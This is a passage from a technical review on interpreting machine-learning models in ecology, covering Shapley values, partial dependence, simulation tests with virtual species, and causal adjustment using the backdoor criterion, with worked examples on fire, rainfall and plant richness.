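| 2 · rainfall | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 |

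The marginal shares show which driver each model uses. The conditional shares hardly change between models because they mostly reflect the correlation in the data. An ecologist cannot determine from either whether the plants respond to temperature or to rain.

Researchers have disagreed about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that absent inputs should be drawn unconditionally (the marginal version), contrary to the theory then behind the SHAP software. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the right version depends on the application. They gave one example from credit risk and one from biology, and a different version worked better in each. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticized both versions,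 because the conditional one requires a further model of how the inputs are related and the marginal one feeds the trained model inputs unlike any in its data.

The second fault also affects partial dependence. Among real sites with a temperature of 1, rainfall averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a rainfall of −2 is more than six standard deviations away. Drawing rainfall independently of temperature gives values below −2 about 2% of the time. This does no harm in a model without rainfall, but a neural network could predict almost anything for such sites.

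The original SHAP paper used conditional values, but Whitehouse and colleagues report that SHAP's developers later switched to marginal values, which the most common software now computes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent TreeSHAP releases also compute marginal values. In an audit with human analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional values considerably raised the analysts' confidence without making them more accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, endorses the advice that every paper should say which version it computed.

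The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs and ignores causal links between them in the real world, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains. Warming a mountain also melts its snow, but the calculation changes temperature and draws snow cover at random, regardless of the temperature. That paper and *cc-Shapley* (2026) propose versions that account for these links, but the ecologist has to supply the causal structure.

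### From single values to plots and maps

Each site has one Shapley value per driver. A dependence plot for one driver shows each site as a point, with the driver's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. If sites with the same temperature have different Shapley values for temperature, the effect of temperature in the model depends on other drivers. Colouring the points by a second driver can suggest which ones.

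Plotting the values by location instead gives a map of where each driver raises or lowers the prediction. *Digging deeper* (2025) made such maps for earthworm species and also averaged the values to rank the drivers overall. Analysts usually rank drivers by the average of the absolute values, since positive and negative values cancel. Because the values add up, they can also be summed for groups of drivers. *Deconstructing the geography* (2024) split each location's suitability for freshwater fish into contributions from natural factors and human threats. The same formula can divide a model's accuracy instead of a prediction, as in *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability* (2025).

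### Mammals under future climates

Maps of this kind are the main result of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Reveals Spatially Divergent Effects of Global Change on Mammals*, which Song, Frazier and colleagues published in October 2026. For each of 1,992 land mammals, they trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on occurrence records and background points in a 10 km grid. The 16 candidate drivers were 13 climate variables and three land cover types, and each species' model used its own selection.

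Song and colleagues computed Shapley values for every grid cell under the climate of 1981–2010, then again with projected climate and land cover. They looked for cells where a driver's Shapley value changed sign, meaning that the driver switched between favouring and disfavouring the species. Under fairly high emissions, the maximum temperature of the warmest month turned unfavourable by 2041–2070 over 23.1% of the habitat within reach of the median species. Annual mean temperature turned unfavourable over 19.3%, and over 23.5% among the species with the smallest ranges. The contribution of annual mean temperature decreased across about 72% of the land surface and increased across about 27%, mostly at high latitudes and in mountains.

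The paper's abstract states that the framework is not designed to infer causation, and the discussion repeats this for Shapley values in general. Elsewhere the wording is less careful, as when the paper describes climate extremes that "impose" impacts and temperature that will "drive" exposure. The study design supports the cautious reading, because the models were trained on differences between places and not on how any population responded to warming. The projections therefore assume that a place that warms will come to resemble places that are already warm. Song and colleagues also removed one of any two drivers with a correlation above 0.7, preferring to keep annual mean temperature and annual rainfall. This limits how much marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ, but some of what the maps attribute to annual mean temperature may belong to a variable that was removed.

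In a test on 100 virtual species with known responses, the Shapley values closely matched the true contributions. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the relevant drivers are in the model, but it can't show whether a real mammal responds to one of these 16 drivers or to an unmeasured one.

### Water hyacinth and insects

In *An earth observation and explainable machine learning approach*, Singh, Rosman and colleagues (2025) aimed to help managers decide where and how to control water hyacinth, an invasive water plant, in South Africa. They trained a random forest on 82 variables to distinguish 27,206 water bodies with the plant from 221,164 without it. When they tested it on separate blocks of the country, 89% of the water bodies it classed as invaded were invaded according to their map.

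At Roodekoppies Dam, which has a known infestation, the forest predicted a probability of 0.517, compared with a national average of 0.114. The largest contribution, +0.13, came from a relatively mild minimum temperature of 2.9 °C in the coldest month. Rainfall of 474 mm a year contributed −0.03. Across the country, the Shapley values for minimum temperature rose above zero at about 2.5 °C and jumped again at about 5 °C. When the Shapley values were averaged over 5 km blocks, climate mattered most near the coast and other variables, such as land cover, inland.

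Singh and colleagues warn that their model is correlative, but they interpret the temperature thresholds as limits on the plant's survival and suggest using them to decide where to release insects that feed on it. Experiments independently support this interpretation for cold, showing that freezing air kills the parts of the plant above water. Most other contributions have no such support. Singh and colleagues offer several explanations for rainfall's contribution of −0.03 at Roodekoppies, including stranded plants, floods and a lack of nutrients, but the model provides no way to tell which is correct. It has no data on nutrients in the water or on past control efforts, both of which could be confounders.

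The map of infestations is also a problem, because Singh and colleagues took it from an earlier classifier that identified water hyacinth from climate, topography and satellite images. The new forest may therefore have partly relearned the old classifier's rules about temperature. Field surveys of presence and absence would test the thresholds more fairly, but only 98 surveyed sites were available.

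In *Trait mediation explains decadal distributional shifts*, Bourhis, Milne and colleagues (2025) use more causal language than the other studies here. They trained neural networks on records of 1,252 insect species in Great Britain from 1990 onwards, with 30 environmental drivers and the species' traits as inputs. To find what they call the local causes of change, they estimated the average slope of each driver's effect and multiplied it by the trend in that driver in each square kilometre. Rising average temperature was the most widespread leading cause of increases in occupancy (the predicted probability that a species is present), and rising summer rainfall was the most widespread leading cause of declines. Growing urban cover was the leading negative driver on 17% of the map.

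Unlike the mammal study, which fitted its models to a single baseline climate, this one followed changes over three decades, but its records are still observational. Rain may keep insects hidden or volunteers at home, so wetter summers could produce fewer records without any loss of insects. Bourhis and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how rainfall interacts with recorders' behaviour. Their maps are therefore better read as showing associations than causes.

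Their calculation, as they describe it, is also simpler than the Shapley formula. They replaced one driver at a time with 50 background values, kept the others at their real values, and took the difference in the prediction. This covers only the orders in which that driver is added last. The result is the same in an additive model, where each driver's effect is independent of the others, but it can differ when drivers interact. For example, if a model multiplies two uncorrelated, standardised drivers that both equal 1 at the site, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0, so each driver has a Shapley value of 0.5. Replacing one driver at a time gives each a value of 1, and their sum is twice the difference between the prediction and the average.

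### Unstable values

Software that relies on random samples can give a different explanation each time it runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this on income, credit and diabetes data, with several kinds of tree models and neural networks. In one example, the top three reasons for refusing a loan were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Rerunning the software with the same model and applicant gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history instead.

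Each run used 100 reference cases, a common number in the software's tutorials. Hwang and colleagues found that the order of the top inputs could change a good deal even when the usual measure of distance between two sets of values was small. This also happened with confident predictions. Better sampling made the values differ less in size but did not remove the changes in rank.

More computation can partly stabilise these explanations. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations became steadier as the reference set grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, but one of their own runs, on 9,000 cases, took about 24 hours. Song and colleagues increased the number of random repetitions for each mammal until the values stopped moving closer to those from 10,000 repetitions. They measured closeness by correlation, which could stay high even if the leading driver at a particular site changed.

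Repeating the explanation more times does not help if the model itself is unstable. On the smaller data sets that Hwang and colleagues tested (392 and 988 cases), retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation. Many ecological data sets are no larger. Bourhis and colleagues dealt with this instability by training 20 versions of each network on different resamples of the data and highlighting only the effects that were consistent in at least 15.

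### The choice of reference sites

A Shapley value compares a site with the reference sites, so its meaning also depends on the reference data. In the model f = 2 · temperature, a site with a temperature of 1 has a marginal value of +2 for temperature if the reference sites average 0, and −1 if they average 1.5. Both values are correct. This matters for the mammal maps, where the main result is a change in the sign of a driver's contribution, from favourable to unfavourable. A different reference set would move the point where the contribution crosses zero.

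Summarising the reference data can be misleading for the same reason. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, replacing the data with a few cluster averages made the Shapley values vary less from run to run, but they could be far from the values based on the full data. Ecologists should report which reference sites they used, such as all surveyed sites in the country or only those in the same catchment, and why.

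### When the plot rises and the prediction falls

Dependence plots are easy to mistake for response curves. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show a heart disease model in which the Shapley values for age rise with age among patients similar to a given patient. But increasing that patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk.

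A small ecological example has the same problem. Suppose half the sites in a region are cool and dry and half are warm and wet, and a model predicts these numbers of species:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 10 | 16 |
| Warm | 20 | 14 |

The average prediction over real sites is 12 species. With absent drivers drawn independently, temperature has a Shapley value of −2 at every cool, dry site and +2 at every warm, wet one, while rainfall has a value of 0 at both. At a wet site, the model predicts fewer species when it is warm (14) than when it is cool (16), yet the dependence plot for temperature rises without scatter, as if temperature had a clear positive effect. The plot rises only because the model predicts 20 species at warm, dry sites, which do not exist.

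Günther and colleagues explain that changing one driver can also change the Shapley values of all the others, but the plot shows the values for only one driver. The mammal study may contain an example. In the Amazon and central Africa, the contribution of forest fell as forest cover increased, which Song and colleagues suggest may reflect growing climatic stress. If so, climate changed the Shapley values for forest cover, and the map of those values partly reflects climate.

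This problem does not arise in an additive model, where the dependence plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with the driver. Few machine learning models are additive overall, but Günther and colleagues argue that many may be nearly additive among similar cases. They propose an "explanation card" that shows the Shapley values for a case and its 50 nearest neighbours, along with the largest and smallest change in prediction when the input varies and everything else stays fixed. The plot is a fair guide to the model in that neighbourhood if these two limits are close together, but not if they are far apart. An ecologist can do much the same by drawing ICE curves for similar sites over the dependence plot.

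### Confidence intervals

Critics have also objected that Shapley values usually come without a measure of statistical uncertainty. In October 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues provided uncertainty intervals for overall importance, measured as the average absolute or squared marginal Shapley value. The intervals concern the true average response at given conditions rather than one fitted model's predictions, and they correct for errors in estimating that response. For conditional values, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports no known earlier method with comparable guarantees.

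The intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues improve on a bare ranking, but they depend on the assumption that every combination of conditions the calculation creates by mixing two sites is possible in the population the data came from. Ecological data often violate this assumption. The hot, snow-covered sites that partial dependence can create would violate it.

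## Tests on simulated data where the true relationship is known

A confidence interval shows how much a curve might vary from sample to sample, but not whether the curve is right. Checking that requires knowing how temperature really affects richness, which nobody knows for field data. Meynard, Leroy and Kaplan (2019), in *Testing methods in species distribution modelling using virtual species*, point out that ecologists often lack detailed knowledge of what determines a species' range. Distribution models also tend to cover whole regions or continents, where replicated experiments are impossible. Fernandes, Scherrer and Guisan, in *How much should one sample to accurately predict the distribution of species*, used artificial data because real data cannot show unambiguously what makes a model accurate.

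Researchers choose the relationship in artificial data, so they can check whether a method recovers it. Olden and colleagues did this in 2004 for rankings based on a network's weights.

Accurate predictions are a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose a region has equal numbers of cool and warm plots, and a plant occurs on 20% of the cool plots and 60% of the warm ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupied plot gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen empty one, with ties counting as half. A model that correctly predicts 0.2 for cool plots and 0.6 for warm ones has an AUC of 0.71. Models that predict 0.39 and 0.41, or 0.01 and 0.99, have the same AUC, although the first makes temperature look almost irrelevant and the second makes it look decisive.

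Meynard and colleagues reviewed about 60 simulation studies and found that a model can classify sites well with the wrong response curves, and that a model with exactly the right probabilities can have an AUC well below 1. Squared error would identify the correct model of the three, but even this can fail when drivers are collinear.

### A simulated world of species richness

Yu and colleagues built an imaginary world of 64,620 grid cells and gave each one a species richness according to this formula:

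richness = 100 × [ 0.6 · f₁(temperature) + 0.3 · f₂(rainfall) + 0.1 · f₃(fire frequency) ]

Each f runs from 0 to 1 and includes random noise. Richness peaks at intermediate temperatures, rises with rainfall and then levels off, and falls as fires become more frequent. Dropping 166 cells with richness outside the range 0–100 left 64,454 cells.

The drivers overlap in space, as they do in nature. Temperature is highest near the equator and rainfall in the middle of the map, while fire is most frequent in warm places with moderate rain. Two spurious variables, V1 and V2, have no effect on richness. V1 increases from west to east, and V2 is partly correlated with the real drivers. Ecologists often include such variables because a data set happens to contain them.

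Yu and colleagues drew random samples of 100 cells and of 500 to 5,500 cells in steps of 500, with 100 repetitions at each size. They trained random forests and boosted regression trees on the samples, with and without V1 and V2, and extracted response curves. They scored each curve with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of points in the same order as on the true curve minus the share in the opposite order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

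For partial dependence, removing the spurious variables had these effects:

| Driver | True curve | Tau with V1 and V2 | Tau without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Hump | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rainfall | Rises, then levels off | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fire frequency | Falls | 0 | 0.8 |

The curve for fire put 90% of the pairs in the right order when the model excluded V1 and V2, but only half, no better than guessing, when it included them. Accuracy therefore fell most for fire, the weakest driver, and the weakest driver is often the one a manager can change.

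More data helped little while the spurious variables were included. After they were removed, accuracy improved with sample size up to about 2,000 cells and then levelled off. A larger sample averages out noise but doesn't stop a random forest from using a spurious variable in place of the real driver.

Tau depends only on the order of the values, so a curve with the right shape but a tenth of the true height would still score 1. So would a straight line for rainfall or fire, if it sloped in the right direction. The test therefore mainly checks direction for those two drivers, and it checks shape more strictly only for temperature, where the true curve has a hump.

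The spurious variables were also easy to remove in the simulation because Yu and colleagues had created them. Their advice to include only variables with clear causal effects on the response is sensible, but ecologists have to use their knowledge of the organisms to decide which variables qualify, and they may be wrong. A variable without a direct effect may also be the only available proxy for an unmeasured driver. The models without V1 and V2 had all three real drivers and nothing else, so their scores of 0.8 and 0.9 come from unusually favourable conditions.

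### Recovering the ranking

The same simulation tested the four importance measures that Yu and colleagues compared. With V1 and V2 present, Gini, split and conditional permutation importance all ranked temperature first, rainfall second and fire third. Ordinary permutation importance ranked them in the wrong order. Gini and split importance assigned considerable importance to the spurious variables, and none of the measures consistently recovered the weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Larger samples made the scores less variable but did not reliably make them more accurate.

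Removing V1 and V2 improved all the measures except conditional permutation, which still gave temperature too much importance and the other two drivers too little. Gini and split importance then came closest to the weights.

The weights are a questionable standard for judging Gini and permutation importance, because both measures grow with the square of an effect. If the three drivers were independent and their curves varied equally, the squared weights would be 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and the correct shares of variance would be 78%, 20% and 2%. Conditional permutation importance may therefore have exaggerated temperature's importance less than it seems. Gini importance may have come closer to the weights partly because a forest spreads its splits over all the available inputs. The drivers rank in the same order by weight and by share of variance, so the ranking is more secure.

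### Why partial dependence beat accumulated local effects

For both kinds of tree ensemble, partial dependence generally recovered the true curves better than accumulated local effects did. The formula for richness is additive, so both methods estimate the same curve and differ only in their errors.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out where such errors come from. For partial dependence at a given driver value, the expected squared error is

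error = bias² + model variance + estimation variance

Bias is the average distance between the estimated and true curves. The two variances measure the sources of uncertainty described earlier, the choice of training data and the limited number of sites. The second, the estimation variance, equals the variance of the ICE curves divided by the number of sites. If the model contains no interactions with the driver, centring makes these curves identical, so the estimation variance is zero and ten sites give the same centred curve as ten thousand.

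A random forest trained on noisy data usually learns some spurious interactions, even when the true relationship is additive. Partial dependence averages these over all the sampled cells. This does no harm if the true relationship is additive, because distant cells are then as informative about temperature's effect as nearby ones. Accumulated local effects use only the cells within each temperature interval, then add up the results along with their errors. Heiß and colleagues found this method particularly sensitive to sample size in their simulations.

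Additivity is probably only part of the explanation, because accumulated local effects did far better in Apley's simulation, where the response was also additive. His two inputs were almost equal, whereas the drivers in the richness simulation are only partly correlated. Across the two simulations, partial dependence did better when correlation was moderate and accumulated local effects did better when it was very strong. Neither simulation included interacting drivers, for which the two methods estimate different curves.

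Heiß and colleagues also compared curves computed from training data with curves computed from held-out data. In theory, held-out data give less biased curves, but the bias from using training data was negligible, and having more sites mattered more than avoiding it. Averaging over several models by cross-validation reduced model variance, especially for models that overfit.

### Where the samples come from

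Yu and colleagues sampled their world at random, which field ecologists can rarely do. Much of the research on the effects of uneven sampling uses virtual species, which are imaginary species with a known response to the environment. Meynard and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Define how suitable each combination of conditions is for the species.
2. Apply this function to a real or simulated landscape.
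3. Convert suitability into presence or absence in each cell.
4. Sample the cells as a survey might.
5. Fit a distribution model to the sample and compare it with the truth.

The third step can change the true relationship. If the species occurs wherever suitability exceeds 0.5, a gradual rise in suitability from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes a jump from certain absence to certain presence. A model that finds this jump is correct, even though it does not match the smooth curve from step 1. Drawing each presence at random, with a probability that depends on suitability, keeps the response gradual.

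Bazzichetto, Lenoir and colleagues, in *Effect of sampling strategies on the response curves estimated by plant species*, drew presences at random in this way for two virtual plants in the Abruzzo region of Italy. In both cases the probability of occurrence p followed

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β₁ · rainfall + β₂ · temperature + β₃ · temperature²

Both plants prefer wet places, but the generalist tolerates a wider range of temperatures. It does best at about 7.5 °C, and the odds of finding it are 56% lower at a site 3 °C warmer or cooler. The specialist does best at about 9 °C, and the odds of finding it are 85% lower at a site 3 °C warmer or cooler.

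Bazzichetto and colleagues chose sites in six ways: at random, on a regular grid, in proportion to the area of each climate type, in rugged terrain, near roads, and evenly across all combinations of temperature and rainfall. For each method, they simulated 500 surveys at every sample size from 200 to 500 cells, in steps of 50.

For the generalist, even coverage of the climate worked best and roadside sampling worst. The mean squared error of the temperature coefficients was 75% lower with even coverage. The plant was more common away from roads, so roadside surveys probably missed some of the conditions that suit it. Even coverage also weakened the correlation between temperature and rainfall in the sample, which makes their effects easier to separate. The correlation averaged −0.46, compared with −0.60 near roads and −0.65 for random sampling.

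With even coverage, the most precise method estimated on average that each extra 100 mm of rain raised the generalist's odds by 111%, when the true figure was 105%. This was the largest bias of any method for rainfall, but the estimates varied so little that the total error was still the lowest.

The ranking of the sampling methods changed for the specialist. Sampling rugged terrain gave the best temperature curve, and even coverage gave the worst at nearly all sample sizes. Bazzichetto and colleagues suspect that sampling rugged terrain did well because it oversampled the region's most common temperatures, which happened to be close to the plant's optimum. A specialist of colder places might have given a different result. Larger samples reduced the differences between methods for both plants.

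These logistic regressions used exactly the right formula, so the errors came entirely from the data. The experiment shows that a biased survey can distort a curve even when the model's formula is correct. A random forest or a neural network also has to learn the shape of the response from the data, and the experiment does not measure how much error that adds.

Some studies that Meynard and colleagues reviewed suggest that a model needs at least 50 to 100 presences, though the number varies widely with the species and the survey. Sample size usually matters most below about 50 presences, but uneven sampling can be the bigger problem above that. *Testing the skill of a species distribution model using a 21st Century* used a simulated ocean and sampled its plankton as ships had historically sampled the real ocean. Bias in where and when the samples were taken caused more error than the number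 of samples. Predictions for the end of the century were poor, partly because the relationships between plankton and the environmental variables changed over time, so a curve that is correct for today's ocean can still fail as a forecast.

### Tests with neural networks

None of the models in the richness world was a neural network. Harisena's (2019) master's thesis, *Factors affecting variable importance estimations from species distribution models*, included neural networks among its eight types of model, along with random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of regression. Its virtual species responded to four drivers. Harisena gave one driver 25 levels of spatial autocorrelation (similarity between neighbouring places) and measured each driver's importance by randomising that driver.

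All eight types of model gave too much importance to drivers that varied smoothly across the map. They also ranked drivers with a hump-shaped effect above drivers with a straight-line effect. Random forests and support vector machines (a method that separates presences from absences with a boundary) were the least affected. Denser sampling made no visible difference.

Temperature usually changes gradually over a landscape, while soil can change within metres. Some of the importance that distribution models give to climate may therefore come from this bias. The bias is also relevant to the richness world, where temperature was easy to rank first because it had both the largest weight and the only hump. Harisena's experiment examined importance scores, though, so it doesn't show whether networks recover the curves themselves.

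Climate scientists have tested explanations of neural networks more directly. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) describes artificial data generated by a formula that gives each input's true contribution to every output. Several methods that divide a prediction among its inputs came very close to the true contributions. The network's slopes did not match them because a slope measures how much the output changes as an input changes, rather than how much that input contributes to the output.

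Even when the true relationship is known, different methods can give different values, each correct by its own definition. For example, if f = x² and x = 3, the slope is 6. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 18, a quick estimate of how much x contributes. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes from a starting value to x, gives exactly how much f changes between them. This is 9 when starting from 0 and 5 when starting from 2.

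The artificial geoscience data were additive, like the richness world. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system with strong interactions, the Lorenz-63 model of a moving fluid. Three equations determine how its state changes:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state traces a path shaped like a butterfly, circling within one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change can determine which wing it enters. Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its R² on test data was 0.9999.

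They calculated reference values from the equations alone for three families of explanation: slopes, slopes multiplied by the input, and changes from a chosen baseline. They then applied seven explanation methods to the network. The sizes of the values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference from the same family, except for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Correlations with a reference from the wrong family were only 0.19 to 0.33. Two methods can therefore disagree strongly without either being faulty, and a sound method will look faulty if it is tested against a reference from the wrong family.

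The explanations were often furthest from the references where the forecasts were best. Within the wings, forecast errors were small but the network's slopes could be wrong, while near the crossing the forecasts were worse and the slopes more realistic. Higgs and colleagues reason that small errors grow little within the wings, so a network can forecast well there without learning the correct dynamics, but it needs the correct dynamics to forecast well near the crossing.

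Some of this pattern may come from measuring agreement by the direction of the two sets of values, which is easier to match where one effect dominates, as it does near the crossing. The main point still holds, because the slopes within the wings were wrong even in a network with an almost perfect score. Similarly, a model of a fish population that returns to roughly the same size every year could forecast next year's number well and still be wrong about the effect of a warmer summer.

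The Lorenz system is much simpler than any ecosystem. It has three inputs, no missing drivers and no measurement noise, and the network had a very long record to learn from. The test shows that even under these conditions, high accuracy does not guarantee correct slopes. It does not estimate how large the errors would be in a network trained on a few hundred plots.

### Simulating a response on real plots

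Researchers choose how to simulate their data, and a method can look good because those choices suit it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing methods on eleven types of simulated data, taken from the papers that introduced or evaluated several of those methods. Other researchers simulate the ecosystem in more detail. *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling* (2025) uses a simulated forest to test whether a network can recover a known growth function, and *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar test with simulated soil carbon.

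An ecologist can also build a test around her own data. Meynard and colleagues note that a real landscape has the advantage of realistic collinearity, and that some researchers fit a simple model to a real species and then treat the fitted relationship as the truth. For a study of fire and plant richness, she could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the real plots with their measured temperature, rainfall and fire frequency.
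2. Replace the observed richness with values from a formula in which fire has no effect.
3. Add enough noise for a model to be about as accurate as the one trained on the real counts.
4. Train the same type of model with the same settings, and draw its curve for fire.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then do the same with a formula in which fire reduces richness.

If the curves from the first formula often fall as steeply as the curve from the real data, that curve is weak evidence that fire affects richness. A flat curve from the real data is weak evidence of no effect if the second formula also usually produces flat curves. She can also simulate a variable that affects both fire and richness, then leave it out of the model to see how far a confounder of that strength would shift the curve.

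## When a fitted response is also a causal effect

Simulating a confounder shows how far it could shift a curve, but an ecologist first has to work out which variables might be confounders. Suppose she wants to know how many plant species a reserve would gain or lose if it burned more often. Her survey also recorded rainfall, shrub cover and the number of butterfly species. A model that uses all of these will probably predict plant richness best, but its curve for fire may not answer her question, depending on which variables affect which others.

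### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Rainfall is a confounder because wet places burn less often and also support more plant species. Places with few fires would therefore have more plant species even if fire did no harm. Adding rainfall to the model removes this misleading part of the association by comparing places with similar rainfall.

Fire clears shrubs, which lets more light reach small plants. Shrub cover is therefore a mediator, a variable through which the driver, here fire, affects the response. Comparing places with equal shrub cover leaves out this benefit of burning.

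The number of butterfly species is a collider, a variable that both the driver (fire) and the response (the number of plant species) influence. Fire kills caterpillars, while a greater variety of plants feeds more kinds of butterfly. If two places have the same number of butterfly species but one burns more often, that place probably has more plant species, which offset the effect of losing caterpillars. Comparing places with equal numbers of butterfly species can therefore make fire appear to increase the number of plant species even if it has no effect on them.

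Four made-up equations show how large these distortions can be:

fire = −rainfall + noise
shrubs = −fire + noise
richness = 3 · rainfall − 2 · fire − shrubs + noise
butterflies = richness − fire + noise

Rainfall and the four noise terms are independent of one another, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One extra unit of fire lowers richness by 2 directly and raises it by 1 through the loss of shrubs, so the total effect is −1. With unlimited data, linear regressions on different sets of inputs would give these results:

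| Inputs besides fire | Coefficient for fire | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 0.66 |
| Rainfall | −1 | 0.89 |
| Rainfall, shrubs | −2 | 0.95 |
| Rainfall, butterflies | +0.33 | 0.96 |
| Rainfall, shrubs, butterflies | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Only the model with fire and rainfall gives the total effect of fire. Leaving out rainfall overstates the harm, because each extra unit of fire comes with half a unit less rain on average, which itself lowers richness by 1.5. Adding shrubs to the model with fire and rainfall gives −2, the direct effect fire would have if shrub cover stayed the same. Adding butterflies instead of shrubs reverses the sign of the fire coefficient. The model with every variable predicts best, but its fire coefficient of −0.5 is neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

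### The backdoor criterion

In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a rule for choosing which variables to include, called the backdoor criterion. To use it, the ecologist draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and no loops. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain the rule for readers from machine learning. A path is any series of arrows that connects the driver to the response, whichever way the arrows point, and a backdoor path begins with an arrow into the driver. A set of variables is enough to isolate the driver's total effect if it meets two conditions:

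- It contains nothing that the driver affects, directly or indirectly.
- It blocks every backdoor path.

A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider there. It also blocks a path that has a collider if it includes neither the collider nor anything the collider affects.

In the fire example, the only backdoor path is fire ← rainfall → richness, and including rainfall in the model blocks it. The model has to exclude shrubs and butterflies because fire affects both.

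Some variables are confounders on one path and colliders on another. Suppose livestock graze the reserve. Grazing removes the dry grass that feeds fires and affects plant richness, so it confounds the effect of fire on richness through the path fire ← grazing → richness. But people from nearby villages light fires and keep livestock, while fertile soil attracts livestock and affects richness. This adds a second backdoor path, fire ← villages → grazing ← soil → richness, on which grazing is a collider. Including grazing in the model blocks the first path but opens the second, so the ecologist also needs to include either distance to the nearest village or soil fertility.

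A researcher may not have measured the variables she needs to estimate a causal effect. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a statistician's blog post, gives this as one reason why good predictions can't replace causal theory. A causal graph helps researchers notice which variables they need but lack, whereas people building a predictive model usually start from the variables they have.

The right set of inputs also depends on the driver. In the model with fire and rainfall, the coefficient for fire is its total effect, but the coefficient for rainfall is 3, while its total effect is 4. The rainfall coefficient leaves out the 1 unit that rain adds by preventing fires, because the model holds fire fixed. An ecologist who draws a curve for every driver from a single model, as is common, may therefore be mixing total effects, direct effects and associations with no causal meaning. Including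 only variables that affect the response, as Yu and colleagues advise, is not enough either, because that rule would keep shrubs in the model.

### When a partial dependence curve is causal

Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's partial dependence has the same formula as Pearl's adjustment for confounders. Partial dependence averages the fitted model's predictions over the other conditions found at the sites, and Pearl's formula averages the true response in the same way:

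E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = average over c of E[ Y | X = x, C = c ]

The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets the driver to x, rather than finding places where it already equals x. The expectation E[ Y | X = x, C = c ] is the true average response at places with driver value x and other conditions c. The model's partial dependence at x equals the average response under do(X = x) if the model has learned that true average and the other inputs C meet the backdoor criterion. The partial dependence curve then shows how the average response would change if someone altered the driver everywhere.

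Partial dependence is still not a test for causation, because whether the backdoor criterion holds depends on the causal graph, which the ecologist has to supply from knowledge of the system. Zhao and Hastie therefore list three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to justify the graph, and a suitable plot.

The data must also include places that have similar rainfall but differ in how often they burn. If dry places always burn often and wet places never do, the model can only estimate richness in dry places without fire by extrapolating. Adjusting for rainfall is still the right approach in principle, but these data don't allow it. The impossible combinations that can distort partial dependence are therefore also a problem for causal estimates.

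If the model includes mediators, partial dependence no longer shows the total effect. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices in 506 suburban areas of Boston. Prices generally rise with distance from the city's employment centres. But in a random forest that also used crime, air pollution and other features of each area, the curves for individual areas fell with distance, mostly close to the city. Perhaps people would pay more to live near work but dislike the crime in central districts. If so, the rise reflects the total effect of distance, and the fall reflects its direct effect.

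Both readings depend on a graph that Zhao and Hastie drew from their own judgement. They advise using such curves to suggest causal hypotheses, not to replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Their analysis of car fuel economy gives another reason for caution, because after adjustment three algorithms all estimated only a small effect of acceleration, but the estimates differed in direction.

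### What ecologists disagree about

Many ecologists choose variables with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues (2022) object in *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences* that such criteria favour models that reproduce the outcomes, whether or not those models represent causal effects accurately. In the fire example with 100 plots, the model with all four variables would score about 135 AIC points better than the one with only fire and rainfall, and analysts often treat a difference of 10 as decisive.

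In *Predictive models aren't for causal inference* (2022), Arif and MacNeil argued that ecologists should stop using predictive model selection to draw causal conclusions, and recommended the backdoor criterion instead.

Ohkubo, Takeda and Uchida (2025), in *Causal and Predictive Data Analysis for Conservation*, used simulations to measure bias in estimates of a treatment effect. The true effect was 1, and the data included every confounder. With strong confounding and 50 observations, the average estimate was 0.84 for models chosen by AIC and 0.74 for LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. With 200 observations, the averages were 0.99 and 0.92. Much of the bias therefore came from having too little data.

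Ohkubo and colleagues compared these methods with weighting sites by their propensity score, which is the probability that a site receives the treatment, given its confounders. This weighting makes the treated and untreated groups similar in all the measured confounders, and the weighted estimates averaged almost exactly 1. But the simulated response was linear, so an ordinary regression that kept all the confounders would also have been unbiased. The simulations therefore support keeping all the confounders more than they support using propensity scores.

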